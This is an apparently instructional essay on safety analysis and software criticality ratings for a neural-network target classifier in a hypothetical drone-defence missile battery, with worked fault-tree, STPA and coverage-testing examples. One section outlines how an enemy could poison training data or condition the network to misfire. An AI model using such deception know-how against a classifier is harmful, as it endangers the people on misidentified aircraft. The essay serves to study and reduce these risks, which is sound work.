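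In the battery, one such interface is the message that carries each track's measurements from the tracker to the network. Suppose the link becomes congested and the rotor-flicker value drops out. Nagy distinguishes *missing* data, which equipment failed to deliver, from *sparse* data, where the equipment worked but had nothing to report. Missing data should appear as a blank, and sparse data usually appears as a zero. If the battery's software fills the blank with a zero, the network receives a report that the object has no rotor, and a slow helicopter may resemble a small fixed-wing drone.

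The table below applies the team's six questions, slightly shortened, to this message.

| Question | Answer for the rotor-flicker value |
| --- | --- |
| Would corruption create variations that need more training? | Yes. The network has never seen a helicopter with no flicker. |
| Must the training data become more complex, or come from different sources? | Yes. It needs a separate code for "missing", and perhaps a camera as a second source. |
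| Will these variations affect the choice of algorithm? | They should. The developers can compare candidates on tracks with the value removed. |
| Will training need many more examples? | Yes, in every class. If only helicopters lack the value, the network may learn that a blank means "helicopter". |
| Will it be hard to create or find enough examples? | No. The developers can delete the value from existing recordings. |
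| Will the added data represent the real effects of corruption? | Only in part. Congestion is likeliest when many objects are in the air, so other values may also arrive late. |

The last answer is the most useful because it shows that the developers need to go back and record what a congested link does. However, the questions are biased towards training the network to cope with bad messages, when conventional code could simply detect the blank and withhold the label. The team raises filtering separately, among its best-practice questions, but for this interface it should probably come first.

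The final recommendation sorts training data into three "modalities". In modality 1, measurements come from several separate sources. In modality 2, they arrive together from one source, such as an image or an already combined track. Modality 3 mixes the two. The battery's record of a track is modality 2, and adding a separate camera report would make it modality 3. Developers can use the distinction to remember which faults to include in training. A combined record can be partly corrupted, while separate sources can also stop reporting one at a time or disagree about when something happened.

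The team worked through these questions for a route-planning function that sorts inputs with 17 attributes into five classes. It does not report whether answering them reduced errors or revealed hazards that an ordinary analysis would have missed, so the questions are best used as prompts.

### Working upwards from the parts

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) is one of several established ways to search for causes. Engineers take each part in turn, list how it can fail, and trace the effects up through the system. This works well for the battery's transponder receiver, which can go silent or report a wrong code, but not for a network's individual weights, because an engineer cannot call a single weight right or wrong.

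Engineers can instead treat each step in preparing the data as a part. For the labelling step, the failure might be "helicopter labelled as drone", and the effect might be a network that fires on helicopters. A second labeller who cannot see the first one's answer could detect the error. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, lists a "data FMEA" and a "data hazard assessment" among possible new analyses. Green also cites a proposal by Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert that safety engineers and data scientists analyse data sets jointly. The ideas are sensible, but Green presents no trial results for them. Going through the steps one at a time can also miss harm that arises from a combination of them, which is a familiar weakness of the method.

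### Working downwards from the mishap

A *fault tree* starts with the mishap and works down through the events that could cause it. If any one of several events is enough, engineers join them with an OR gate and, when the events are rare, add their probabilities to approximate the combined probability. If all of them must happen, engineers use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities, provided the events are independent.

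*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) uses trees without numbers to trace failures to their causes on a ship whose learned software advises on drone swarms. One tree traces an attack on harmless drones to causes that include out-of-date training data and meaningless patterns the software had learned. The team later rated likelihoods from experience because the system was hypothetical.

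Putting a number on the learned event is harder. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, quotes a joint-service handbook that requires engineers to set software errors to 1, meaning certain failure, unless they have analysis to support a lower figure. Smith assumes a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a hardware failure and 1 in 1,000 for an operator error. Suppose that the battery shoots down a civilian aircraft only if the network mislabels it, the transponder check fails and the operator does not step in. With Smith's figures, the probability for each civilian aircraft tracked is:

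P(mishap) = 1 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

Replacing the 1 with an error rate measured on test tracks of civilian aircraft may understate the risk to some of those aircraft. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower the result to 1 in 10 billion. But a network with fixed weights repeats its mistakes, so an average of 1 in 1,000 could mean that it mislabels one uncommon type of helicopter on nearly every flight, in which case the right figure for the people on board is close to 1.

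Multiplying the probabilities is also doubtful, because a helicopter flying behind a hill may give the radar only a short track and also block its own transponder signal, so the network and the check would fail together. In Smith's invented launcher example, lowering the software failure probability tenfold, from 1 to 0.1, cut the probability of an inadvertent launch by a factor of more than 250,000, from about one in a million to about four in a trillion. This was probably because the tree multiplied several software failures as if they were independent. Two networks trained on the same recordings would not fail independently. It is safer to leave the learned event's probability at 1 and use the measured rate only to see how sensitive the result is.

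### Finding danger when nothing has broken

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what information flows back to the controller. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, work out how each could come about, and write requirements to prevent it. The method considers four kinds of unsafe action.

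| Kind of unsafe action | Example from the battery |
| --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The crew recognises an aircraft but does not send the abort command |
| Given when unsafe | The fire-control computer orders a launch at an air ambulance |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The computer orders a launch before an updated label arrives |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Permission for automatic fire stays in force after the drone raid has ended |

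Suppose the network revises its labels every second, but the crew's display updates every five seconds to make it easier to read. The network first labels a helicopter as a hostile drone and corrects the label two seconds later. At four seconds the operator, still looking at the old label, approves the launch. If the specification allows brief early errors, the network, display and operator have all behaved as the designers expected. A fault tree built from component failures could easily omit this case. Analysts using STPA would look for delayed feedback to the operator. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists such delays among the usual human-related causes, along with mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves. The remedy is to require the fire-control computer to check the latest label at the moment of launch.

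As part of research on armaments, the US Army funded a trial of STPA on a learned function in the simulated delivery drone described earlier. Senczyszyn and colleagues could not draw a normal control diagram, because a single network turned sensor readings directly into flight commands. Instead, they divided the mission into phases, identified four unsafe actions for obstacle avoidance, and tested that phase in increasing wind.

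| Wind speed, metres per second | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With no wind and three trees instead of one, the success rate was 90 per cent. The team blamed most failures on steering corrections of the wrong strength, and concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles did not vary in size. That conclusion is generous, because roughly one run in 20 failed at that speed. The team added windy conditions to the training but did not publish the results or compare the method with ordinary testing. Turning up the simulated wind would have revealed the same weakness. The trial still shows that analysts can use STPA to decide what to test when they cannot read the control logic.

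The best evidence that STPA finds serious problems comes from a Google pilot study on service reliability, reported in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Correcting these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this judgement was made in hindsight and the study did not concern errors by a learned classifier.

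For the battery, STPA is the best place to start because it covers the crew and the timing of messages. An FMEA of the data preparation is suited to finding causes of failure that enter before training. Fault trees are most useful later, for checking whether a single event could defeat several protections at once.

### Deception by an enemy

An enemy can deliberately cause a network to mislabel inputs by corrupting its training data (*data poisoning*) or by making small changes to an input (an *adversarial example*). Specialists disagree about whether the safety analysis should cover such attacks or leave them to security engineers.

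Nagy writes that adversarial machine learning "is not considered a system safety issue", although it affects confidence in the model and may need its own analysis. A year earlier, Nagy and Miller listed hacking and deception among the root causes of safety failures and argued that the Navy's weapon safety reviewers needed to consider them. Johnson also counts adversarial attack as a type of failure, and Kroll and Berzins include both poisoning and adversarial examples in their hazard analysis.

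There are practical reasons to keep the subjects apart. Security engineers know how attackers work and may have access to secret intelligence, and an enemy who adapts to each defence does not cause failures at a stable rate. The last point matters little here, because the Department of Defense standard already rates software without a failure probability.

The case for including deception is stronger, because analysts often cannot tell it from ordinary error. Cruz and colleagues describe an enemy who repeatedly sends harmless swarms of surveillance drones past a ship until its software learns to ignore them, and then sends an armed swarm that looks the same. The enemy does not need to hack the software to do this. The drone-defence battery's weights are fixed in use, but the same trick could work if the programme retrained the network on the battery's recordings. An enemy could also fly drones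 the way light aircraft fly, so that the next version of the network learned to fire on light aircraft.

Deception can also remove a protection without interfering with the network. If enemy drones broadcast false civil transponder codes, the crew may switch off the transponder check, leaving the next air ambulance without its best defence. A security team might record this as a successful deception by drones and never consider the ambulance. Safety engineers should therefore list deception as a cause wherever it could lead the battery to fire on the wrong aircraft, and leave security engineers to judge how an enemy might do it and how to make it harder.

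## Assigning the control category and the criticality index

A wrong label from the drone-defence battery's neural network could cause the deaths of everyone on board an air ambulance, so its severity is catastrophic. Engineers must also assign a *software control category* (SCC), which depends on how much the rest of the weapon allows the software to do. Severity and the SCC together determine the *software criticality index* (SwCI).

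### The five control categories

The Department of Defense defines the control categories in long, technical sentences, which come down to the following.

| Category | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Autonomous | The software controls hardware that could cause harm, and nothing can detect a mistake and step in beforehand. |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | The software controls such hardware, but independent mechanisms have time to detect a mistake and step in. The category also covers displays that call for immediate action by an operator to prevent a mishap. |
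| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | The software issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, and redundant, independent protections cover each hazardous condition. The category also covers safety-critical information used for critical decisions, if the system has several such protections. |
| 4 | Influential | The software gives an operator safety-related information, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing. |
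| 5 | No safety impact | The software neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety. |

The category describes a function in its surroundings, so the same network can be in category 1 in one battery and category 3 in another. Whitford (2015) points out in *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial* that the category can also vary between failures of a single function. If the network produces no label, ordinary code can detect the missing output and hold fire, but it does not detect a wrong label. The wrong label is the more critical failure and should determine the rating.

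According to Whitford, engineers claiming category 2 must record how the system detects each failure and which independent mechanism then controls the hazard. To claim category 3, they must list the redundancies and explain how these deal with each type of failure. A programme that can't provide these details should assume category 1.

### The criticality matrix

Engineers look up the index in a matrix from the Department of Defense. Each number in the body of the table below is an SwCI.

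| Severity of the mishap | Control category 1 | Control category 2 | Control category 3 | Control category 4 | Control category 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Negligible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A lower SwCI means more critical software and more work, and SwCI 1 is the only level at which the standard requires engineers to analyse the code itself. Only three of the 20 combinations lead to SwCI 1, but weapon engineers meet them often because most software failures in the systems Whitford works on could be catastrophic. In practice, much of their work falls in the first row.

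The Department of Defense states that the matrix "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like the standard's risk matrix. Suppose the battery's developers retrain the network so that it mislabels one civilian aircraft in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. The risk to aircraft falls, but the index stays the same because the severity and the control category have not changed. Moving the battery from a busy airport to a remote island would also reduce the risk without changing the index, as long as an aircraft might still pass.

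Official documents can blur this distinction. In *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, describes its own version of the matrix as the basis for "the assessment of risk for software". The centre labels the control categories A to E and treats what the standard calls a serious risk as a high one. The Department of Defense allows such alternatives if the responsible military service formally approves them, so a reviewer should check which matrix a programme used before comparing its ratings with another programme's.

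### Three designs for the battery

The severity in all three of the following designs is catastrophic, and the network is identical.

| Design | What happens after the label "hostile drone" | Control category | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate launch | The fire-control computer launches an interceptor at once, and nothing can stop it. | 1 | SwCI 1 |
| Delayed launch | The computer waits eight seconds. A separate processor with its own transponder receiver can cancel the launch. | 2 | SwCI 1 |
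| Completed launch | The computer can only request a launch. A separate launch controller completes the command if two independent checks, one by transponder and one by camera, find no sign of a crewed aircraft. | 3 | SwCI 2 |

Adding the eight-second delay may save many lives. If the separate processor recognises 90 per cent of the civilian aircraft that the network mislabels, it prevents 90 per cent of the mistaken launches. But the index stays at SwCI 1, and the programme must still complete every task that level requires. If the worst mishap were critical instead of catastrophic, the same change would move the index from SwCI 1 to the less demanding SwCI 2.

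The matrix is rightly stricter about catastrophic mishaps. If the launch is only delayed, the missile flies unless something intervenes, so a failed transponder receiver leaves the network in sole control. If the controller must complete the launch, the missile stays in place until the controller acts, and a second check covers the failure of the first. This protection depends on the checks being independent of the network and of each other.

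The delay reduces the probability of the mishap, and engineers can take credit for it when they assess the risk, so it is not a waste of money even though it leaves the index unchanged. But a programme that wants to leave the top level has to remove the software's ability to complete a launch.

The delayed launch could fall into category 1 or 2, depending on how one reads the standard's explanatory notes. The note on category 2 describes software with "no parallel processing, or few interfaces", while the note on category 1 mentions interacting parallel processors. Neural networks usually run on chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once, so a literal reader could put almost any network in category 1. The notes probably concern separate processors that exchange messages and can get out of step, rather than chips that do one calculation quickly. For a catastrophic mishap, the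 choice doesn't change the index, since both categories lead to SwCI 1.

### A network that only recommends

Suppose the network's label appears beside each track on a screen, and the battery cannot launch unless the operator decides to fire. An analyst might choose category 4, which would give SwCI 3, because the software only informs a person.

Category 4 covers information "of a safety-related nature". The standard reserves "safety-related" for marginal and negligible mishaps, a narrower meaning than in everyday English. The label could lead the operator to shoot down an aircraft, so it is safety-*critical* and category 4 does not apply. Whitford reads the category the same way.

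Category 4 seems deliberately to exclude safety-critical information, since the description of category 3, directly above it, refers to information "of a safety-critical nature" and the description of category 4 uses different wording. This reading is hard to reconcile with the matrix, which gives an index for category 4 in the catastrophic and critical rows. Those two entries would have no use if the category never applied to safety-critical information, though they may exist only to complete the grid.

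Category 3 fits if the system has several redundant, independent protections. For example, the operator might see a camera picture and a transponder code as well as the label, and the launcher might be unable to fire into an air corridor. The index would then be SwCI 2. If the label is the only evidence on the screen, category 3 does not fit either.

The remaining option, the part of category 2 that deals with displays, fits awkwardly. It describes an operator who must act at once to prevent a mishap, but this operator would cause the mishap by acting. No category covers the case exactly. Category 2 is the closest because it applies where a software error "will allow, or fail to prevent" a mishap, and choosing it brings the index back to SwCI 1. Two competent analysts could therefore rate the same screen two levels apart, so they should at least write down which words they relied on.

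Dividing the functions finely is another way to reach a milder rating, though an unconvincing one. An analyst might say that the network in the immediate-launch design only supplies information and that the conventional code after it gives the order. But the standard rates a function "in context with its system behavior", and that code turns every "hostile drone" label into a launch without further assessment. Whitford recommends functions of medium size: "arm the missile booster" is about right, "close the K1 relay" is too small, and a whole missile engagement is too large. Whitford's *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (2015) also lists the decision that the battery's network makes, whether a track is friendly or non-hostile, among the typical safety-critical decisions in Navy weapon software.

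### An operator with seconds to act

Suppose that the battery launches automatically after a delay, and that an operator with a stop button replaces the separate processor. Category 1 applies if there is no possibility of "predetermined safe detection and intervention", and category 2 if there is time for it. The analyst therefore has to compare the delay with the time the operator needs to detect and intervene.

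Suppose the operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice a new target, 5 seconds to check it against the camera and 1 second to press the button, 7.5 seconds in all. A 6-second delay is too short, so the function is in category 1 even though the button works. A 12-second delay could support category 2. These figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from trials with tired crews and several tracks on the screen.

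The standard's note on displays doesn't help. Its stated assumption is that the time available "does not exceed" the time required for an adequate response. Taken literally, this would put a display in category 2 when the operator has just enough time or too little. The drafters probably meant that the time required must not exceed the time available.

The word "predetermined" may matter more than the length of the delay. It implies that the designers have decided in advance what the operator will look for and how the operator will respond. The note on category 2 also assumes that the system detects a fault and alerts whoever has to respond, but a wrong label with high confidence triggers no alert. On a strict reading, an operator who watches only the network's own labels has no predetermined way to detect this failure, so the function stays in category 1 however long the delay. A more lenient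 analyst would accept a written procedure for checking every target against the camera. That reading is reasonable only if crews can follow the procedure during a raid, which would have to be shown with evidence about operators.

Requiring the operator to press a button *before* launch doesn't determine the category either. The operator then completes the command, as category 3 requires, but category 3 also assumes that protections can respond within any time limit. If the drone will hit the airfield in 6 seconds and a proper check takes 7.5 seconds, the operator can only approve the launch without a proper check or let the drone through.

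Labels such as "human in control" are too coarse for these cases. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (2024), Laurence Mutuel of the US Army's aviation and missile safety office sorts AI systems into six levels, from 1A, which augments a person's abilities, to 3B, whose decisions nobody can override. The office expected to review systems up to level 3A, where a person can still override the decisions. A level 3A battery could be in control category 1 or 2, depending on whether the person has time to override it. Mutuel reported that the office had begun adapting its criteria for software control, severity and level of rigor to AI.

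### One network with several uses

The battery's designers may find other uses for the labels. Suppose they have adopted the completed-launch design and, to save time, have also made the launcher turn automatically towards any track labelled as a hostile drone.

| Use of the label | Worst mishap | Severity | Control category | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requesting a launch | The battery shoots down an air ambulance | 1 | 3 | SwCI 2 |
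| Turning the launcher | The launcher crushes a soldier working beside it | 1 | 1 | SwCI 1 |
| Sorting recordings for later review | The crew loses some recordings | 4 | 4 | SwCI 4 |

The programme has paid for a launch controller and two independent checks to lower the network to SwCI 2, but a convenience feature has returned it to SwCI 1. The same weights produce the label for all three uses, so engineers can't analyse them less thoroughly for one use than for another. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities expect lower-level functions to take on the criticality of the functions they serve, and a shared function should take on the criticality of the most critical function it serves. A switch that prevents the launcher from turning while anyone is near it would probably cost much less than treating the network as SwCI 1.

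Analysts could disagree about whether the network controls the launcher's movement, since the motor and its controller turn the launcher. The standard's description of category 5 suggests that they should trace the safety-significant data. The category excludes even software that only transports such data, so software that creates it can hardly belong in category 5 just because another program acts on it.

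The problem is harder to notice when the other user belongs to a different programme. Suppose the battery shares its labels by radio, and a second battery nearby uses them to fire automatically. The first battery's design hasn't changed, but its network may now be in category 1. The Department of Defense says that engineers should re-evaluate all control categories when older software joins such a *system of systems*. To do so, they need to know who receives their data, and a convenient data link makes it easy to lose track.

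### A language model that summarises target information

A general-purpose language model is a network trained on large amounts of text that can carry out many kinds of written request. Suppose the programme adds one to read radar reports, flight plans and radio messages and write a two-sentence summary of each track. For one track, it correctly reports that a slow object is approaching from the north without a flight plan, but omits a message from the hospital announcing a helicopter. The operator reads the summary and fires on the object.

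The wording of category 5 clearly excludes the model because its summary provides safety-significant information, though the programme might propose that category if it regards the model as office software. Category 4 is again ruled out because the information bears on a catastrophic mishap and is therefore safety-critical. Category 3 is possible if independent protections would still detect the helicopter. Without them, category 2 is again the nearest fit, and the summariser is at SwCI 1.

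The main dispute would be about whether the operator uses the summary "to make critical decisions", the criterion in category 3. The analyst should base the rating on how the screen and the available time allow the operator to use the summary. The developers may say that it's only background and that the original messages are one click away, but the analyst should check that claim. If the operator has eight seconds and 40 messages, the operator in effect knows only what is in the summary.

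A second difficulty is that the model has no fixed function. An operator who can type a question may ask whether the track is hostile, and the model will probably answer. The battery would then have a second classifier that nobody has listed in the functional hazard analysis. Designers can limit this by removing the text box and allowing only one kind of summary. If they keep the text box, the model should have the rating of the most critical question an operator could plausibly ask. The programme also should not count the summary as an independent check on the classifier if the model receives the classifier's labels as input, because the summary may repeat the classifier's mistake.

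### Civil aviation and IEC 61508

Civilian industries also grade software by criticality. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has levels A to E. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SIL). The rows below list each scheme's levels in order, but levels in the same row are not necessarily equivalent. The aviation figures are the usual ones for large airliners, and the IEC 61508 figures are for functions that operate continuously.

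| Order | MIL-STD-882E | Civil aviation, with target rate of the failure per flight hour | IEC 61508, with target rate of dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most demanding | SwCI 1 | Level A, under 1 in a billion | SIL 4, under 1 in 100 million |
| Second | SwCI 2 | Level B, under 1 in 10 million | SIL 3, under 1 in 10 million |
| Third | SwCI 3 | Level C, under 1 in 100,000 | SIL 2, under 1 in a million |
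| Fourth | SwCI 4 | Level D, often under 1 in 1,000 | SIL 1, under 1 in 100,000 |
| No safety role | SwCI 5 | Level E, none | No level |

SIL and SwCI numbers are easy to confuse because SIL 4 is the most demanding level in its scheme, while SwCI 4 is the least demanding level that still requires any safety work.

The schemes also differ in what sets the level. In DO-178C, it depends on the severity of the failure, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). They argue that a neural network can already meet Level D. DO-178C has no separate rating for control, although a companion standard, ARP4754A, lets engineers use two independent functions at Level B in place of one at Level A. In IEC 61508, the level reflects how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. Engineers sometimes combine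 military and civil practice. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) uses the automotive safety standard because the military one does little to define how to match protective measures to each level of risk.

The civil schemes differ less from MIL-STD-882E than they first appear to, because their target rates apply to a failure of the aircraft system or to a complete safety function. Neither scheme requires engineers to measure a program's failure rate to one in a billion. For the software itself, both use lists of objectives or techniques, much as MIL-STD-882E does.

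Even so, engineers can compare a network's error rate with a target. Suppose the immediate-launch battery tracks ten civilian aircraft an hour and mislabels one in 1,000 as a hostile drone. The battery would fire on an aircraft about once every 100 hours, which is ten million times the rate that the airliner target allows for a catastrophic failure. Under MIL-STD-882E, this network and one that made a millionth as many mistakes would both be rated SwCI 1.

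## What each criticality level requires, and which tasks a neural network cannot meet

The software criticality index determines the *level of rigor* (LOR), the set of analysis and test tasks that engineers must complete for a function. The Department of Defense standard gives a short list of these tasks.

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SwCI 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety-specific testing |
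| SwCI 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| SwCI 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety-specific testing |
| SwCI 4 | None | Safety-specific testing |
| SwCI 5 | None | None |

The list does not explain what a design analysis consists of or what evidence it should produce. Smith (2017), in *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook Implementation Guide*, warns that programmes typically copy the list into their safety plans and do nothing more. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities wrote their guide partly to fix this. In the 2017 edition, Smith counts 27 tasks for SwCI 4, 38 for SwCI 3, 49 for SwCI 2 and 54 for SwCI 1, plus 49 baseline tasks that apply at every level. A function at SwCI 1, the top level, therefore has 103 tasks.

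Most of the required tasks can be done for any kind of software. Engineers can keep a hazard log, attend test reviews and track defects for a neural network as they would for a conventional program. Problems arise with tasks that require someone to compare what the software should do with its internals.

### Requirements, architecture and design

One requirement for the drone-defence battery is that the network shall label civilian aircraft as civilian. Engineers can choose a way to verify this requirement and link it to the hazard of shooting down an air ambulance. At SwCI 1 to 3, they must also review safety requirements for correctness and completeness. This requirement is correct but incomplete, because it does not define which measurements indicate a civilian aircraft.

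In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that training data cannot serve as the missing definition. They study ISO 26262, a car safety standard that also grades software and recommends methods for each grade. They argue that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set covers only its own examples and may not represent the rest. They also reject training as a form of verification. The training program adjusts the model until it fits the examples, so a good fit is to be expected.

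Safety engineers use "architecture" to mean how a system is divided into parts and what passes between them. Machine-learning developers use it to mean the arrangement of a network's layers and *units*, the points where the network adds up its weighted inputs. A programme could therefore file a diagram of six layers with 200 units each under "architecture analysis", and a safety reviewer would learn almost nothing from it.

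The analysis works well in the safety engineers' sense. They can follow the label from the fire-control computer to the launcher and confirm that no route bypasses the transponder check. At SwCI 1 and 2, the guide also requires designers to separate highly critical functions from less critical ones. Designers can separate the network from the program that records tracks, but they can't separate the five classes from one another because they share the same weights.

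Some design tasks are easier for a network than for ordinary code. At SwCI 1 and 2, engineers assess whether the design can cope with heavy demands on memory, processing and timing. A typical network performs the same number of multiplications for every track, so its running time hardly varies. Engineers must also analyse the interfaces of safety-critical units, which might reveal that the tracker sends speeds in knots to a network trained on metres per second. But none of the guide's design tasks covers the choice of training data, training objective and layers, which are the decisions that shape the labels.

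At SwCI 1, engineers must also verify that every variable in a safety-critical module has a "predefined behavior" that serves the function's objective. In conventional code, a variable called `max_drone_speed` might hold the value 150, and a reviewer can check where the program uses it and why. But nobody decided in advance what a network weight of 0.37 should do, and its effect on the label depends on all the other weights. Every weight therefore fails the task on a strict reading. A lenient reading could count multiplying a number by 0.37 as predefined behavior, but then every weight would pass and the reviewer would learn nothing about whether it serves the function's objective.

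### Reading the code

Code-level analysis, the task that fits neural networks worst, is the main addition at SwCI 1. The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) describes several methods, including listing every data item and the routines that use it, tracing how data moves between modules, charting the program's logic, and studying what happens when one task interrupts another. The most common method, reading the source code for errors, is also the least rigorous. According to the handbook, non-nuclear weapon programmes historically failed to call for code-level analysis because of the time and cost, so ordinary software often went without it too.

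A network in use consists of *inference code* and a file of weights. The inference code is a conventional program, perhaps a hundred lines long, that reads the measurements, does the arithmetic and picks the class with the highest score. The table below applies some of the guide's questions, slightly reworded, to each part.

| Question | Inference code | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the programmers coded the intended function correctly? | A reviewer can check the arithmetic. | There is no written rule to check them against. |
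| Is the logic accurate and as simple as necessary? | Usually, because it consists mostly of short loops. | A smaller network might do as well, but the developers would have to train one to find out. |
| Have the programmers allowed for all normal and abnormal inputs? | A reviewer can check that the program rejects missing or impossible values. | The network assigns a class to any list of numbers. |
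| Is there any unused code or unintended functionality? | A reviewer can find it by reading. | A unit that outputs zero in every test may become active for an unfamiliar aircraft. |
| Can corrupted data lead to a wrong decision? | A reviewer can check that the program detects a damaged weights file. | Yes, but inspecting a weight does not reveal which labels would change. |
| Can parallel processes interfere with one another? | Possibly, since networks often run on chips that do many calculations at once. | Not applicable. |

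The middle column is worth completing because a careful reader could find programming mistakes. If a programmer put the classes in the wrong order, the battery could report every bird as a hostile drone. If the battery scaled speeds differently from the training program, many labels would be wrong even though the software did not crash. After checking for such mistakes, the reader would know that the battery runs the trained network correctly, but not whether the network recognises air ambulances.

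The Department of Defense's handbook advises analysts to concentrate on places where the program converts, modifies or creates safety-significant data, or uses it to make decisions. This saves a lot of work in conventional code, where most lines do none of these things. In a neural network, every multiplication modifies data used to compute the label, so analysts would have to examine the whole network. The handbook's table of data items is no more helpful, because it would contain either one row for an array of a million weights or a million rows that differ only in their numbers.

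Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the car standard would still apply despite these difficulties. They judged which methods would work without a specification, and which would work if people could not interpret the implementation. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
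| No specification, but an interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an uninterpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The battery's network has both problems. The study does not score the combination, but the score cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, which is 26 per cent for verification methods and 52 per cent for testing methods. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of each method, and they would differ for a weapon standard. The pattern still makes sense, because reviewers cannot review a network they cannot interpret, and testers need a specification to know what result to expect.

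The researchers also point out that a reviewer could recognise bad logic in an interpretable pedestrian detector without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like. This would help less with the battery, because few people know what the radar echo of a helicopter rotor looks like. Even an interpretable classifier would therefore need specialist reviewers.

### Testing every decision in the code

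*Coverage* measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. The guide requires three kinds, which become stricter as the software becomes more critical:

- At SwCI 1 to 3, the tests must run every statement.
- At SwCI 1 and 2, they must also make every decision, and every condition within it, come out both true and false.
- At SwCI 1, they must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the outcome of its decision by itself.

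Suppose a conventional classifier labels an object as a hostile drone if it is slower than 150 metres per second, broadcasts no transponder code and has a fast rotor flicker. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Slower than 150 m/s | No transponder code | Fast flicker | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | True | True | True | Hostile drone |
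| 2 | False | True | True | Not hostile |
| 3 | True | False | True | Not hostile |
| 4 | True | True | False | Not hostile |

Each of tests 2 to 4 differs from test 1 in only one condition, and the label changes every time. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the code would give the wrong label in at least one test. Coverage can also expose gaps in the requirements. When tests based on the requirements don't run part of the code, under the guide, engineers should add either a test or a missing requirement.

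Now consider a tiny network with two inputs. Let *v* be the object's speed in tens of metres per second, and let *r* be the rate of its rotor flicker on a scale from 0 to 10. Small drones have a high *r* because their rotors spin faster than a helicopter's. The network has two *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

unit 1 = max(0, r − v)

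unit 2 = max(0, v − 5)

score = unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 − 3

If the score is above zero, the label is "hostile drone". Apart from loops, the only decisions in the inference code are whether each unit's sum is positive and whether the final score is positive. Each decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires only that each be true at least once and false at least once, and two tracks are enough for that.

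| Track | v | r | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow drone | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3 | Hostile drone |
| Helicopter on approach | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | Not hostile |

Both tests produce the right label, and MC/DC is complete. But the network gives an air ambulance cruising at 70 metres per second (*v* = 7, *r* = 2) a score of 1 and labels it a hostile drone. Unit 2, which was off in both tests, caused the error. The coverage tool would not report this gap, because the same line of code calculates both units, and the slow-drone test had already made that line's decision both true and false.

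A far larger network would give much the same result. The same few lines of code can process a million weights, so a handful of tracks would still achieve full coverage. Some programs calculate a ReLU with a single instruction that involves no decision, which leaves even less to cover.

A stricter approach would treat each unit's on or off state as a branch of the program. A network of *n* units has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 units. Many of these may be impossible because the inputs cannot switch the units independently. With two input measurements, a single layer of 100 units can produce at most 5,051 patterns. With 30 measurements, the maximum is about 5 × 10²⁵, and testing each pattern once at a million tests per second would take more than a trillion years.

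Covering every pattern would not guarantee correct labels either. In the tiny network, two more tracks complete the set of four patterns:

| Track | v | r | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very fast drone | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Hostile drone |
| Fast drone | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Hostile drone |

All four labels are right, but the network mislabels the air ambulance. Only unit 2 is on for the ambulance, as for the very fast drone. In that pattern the score is 2*v* − 13, so the rotor flicker has no effect and the network classifies anything faster than 65 metres per second as hostile.

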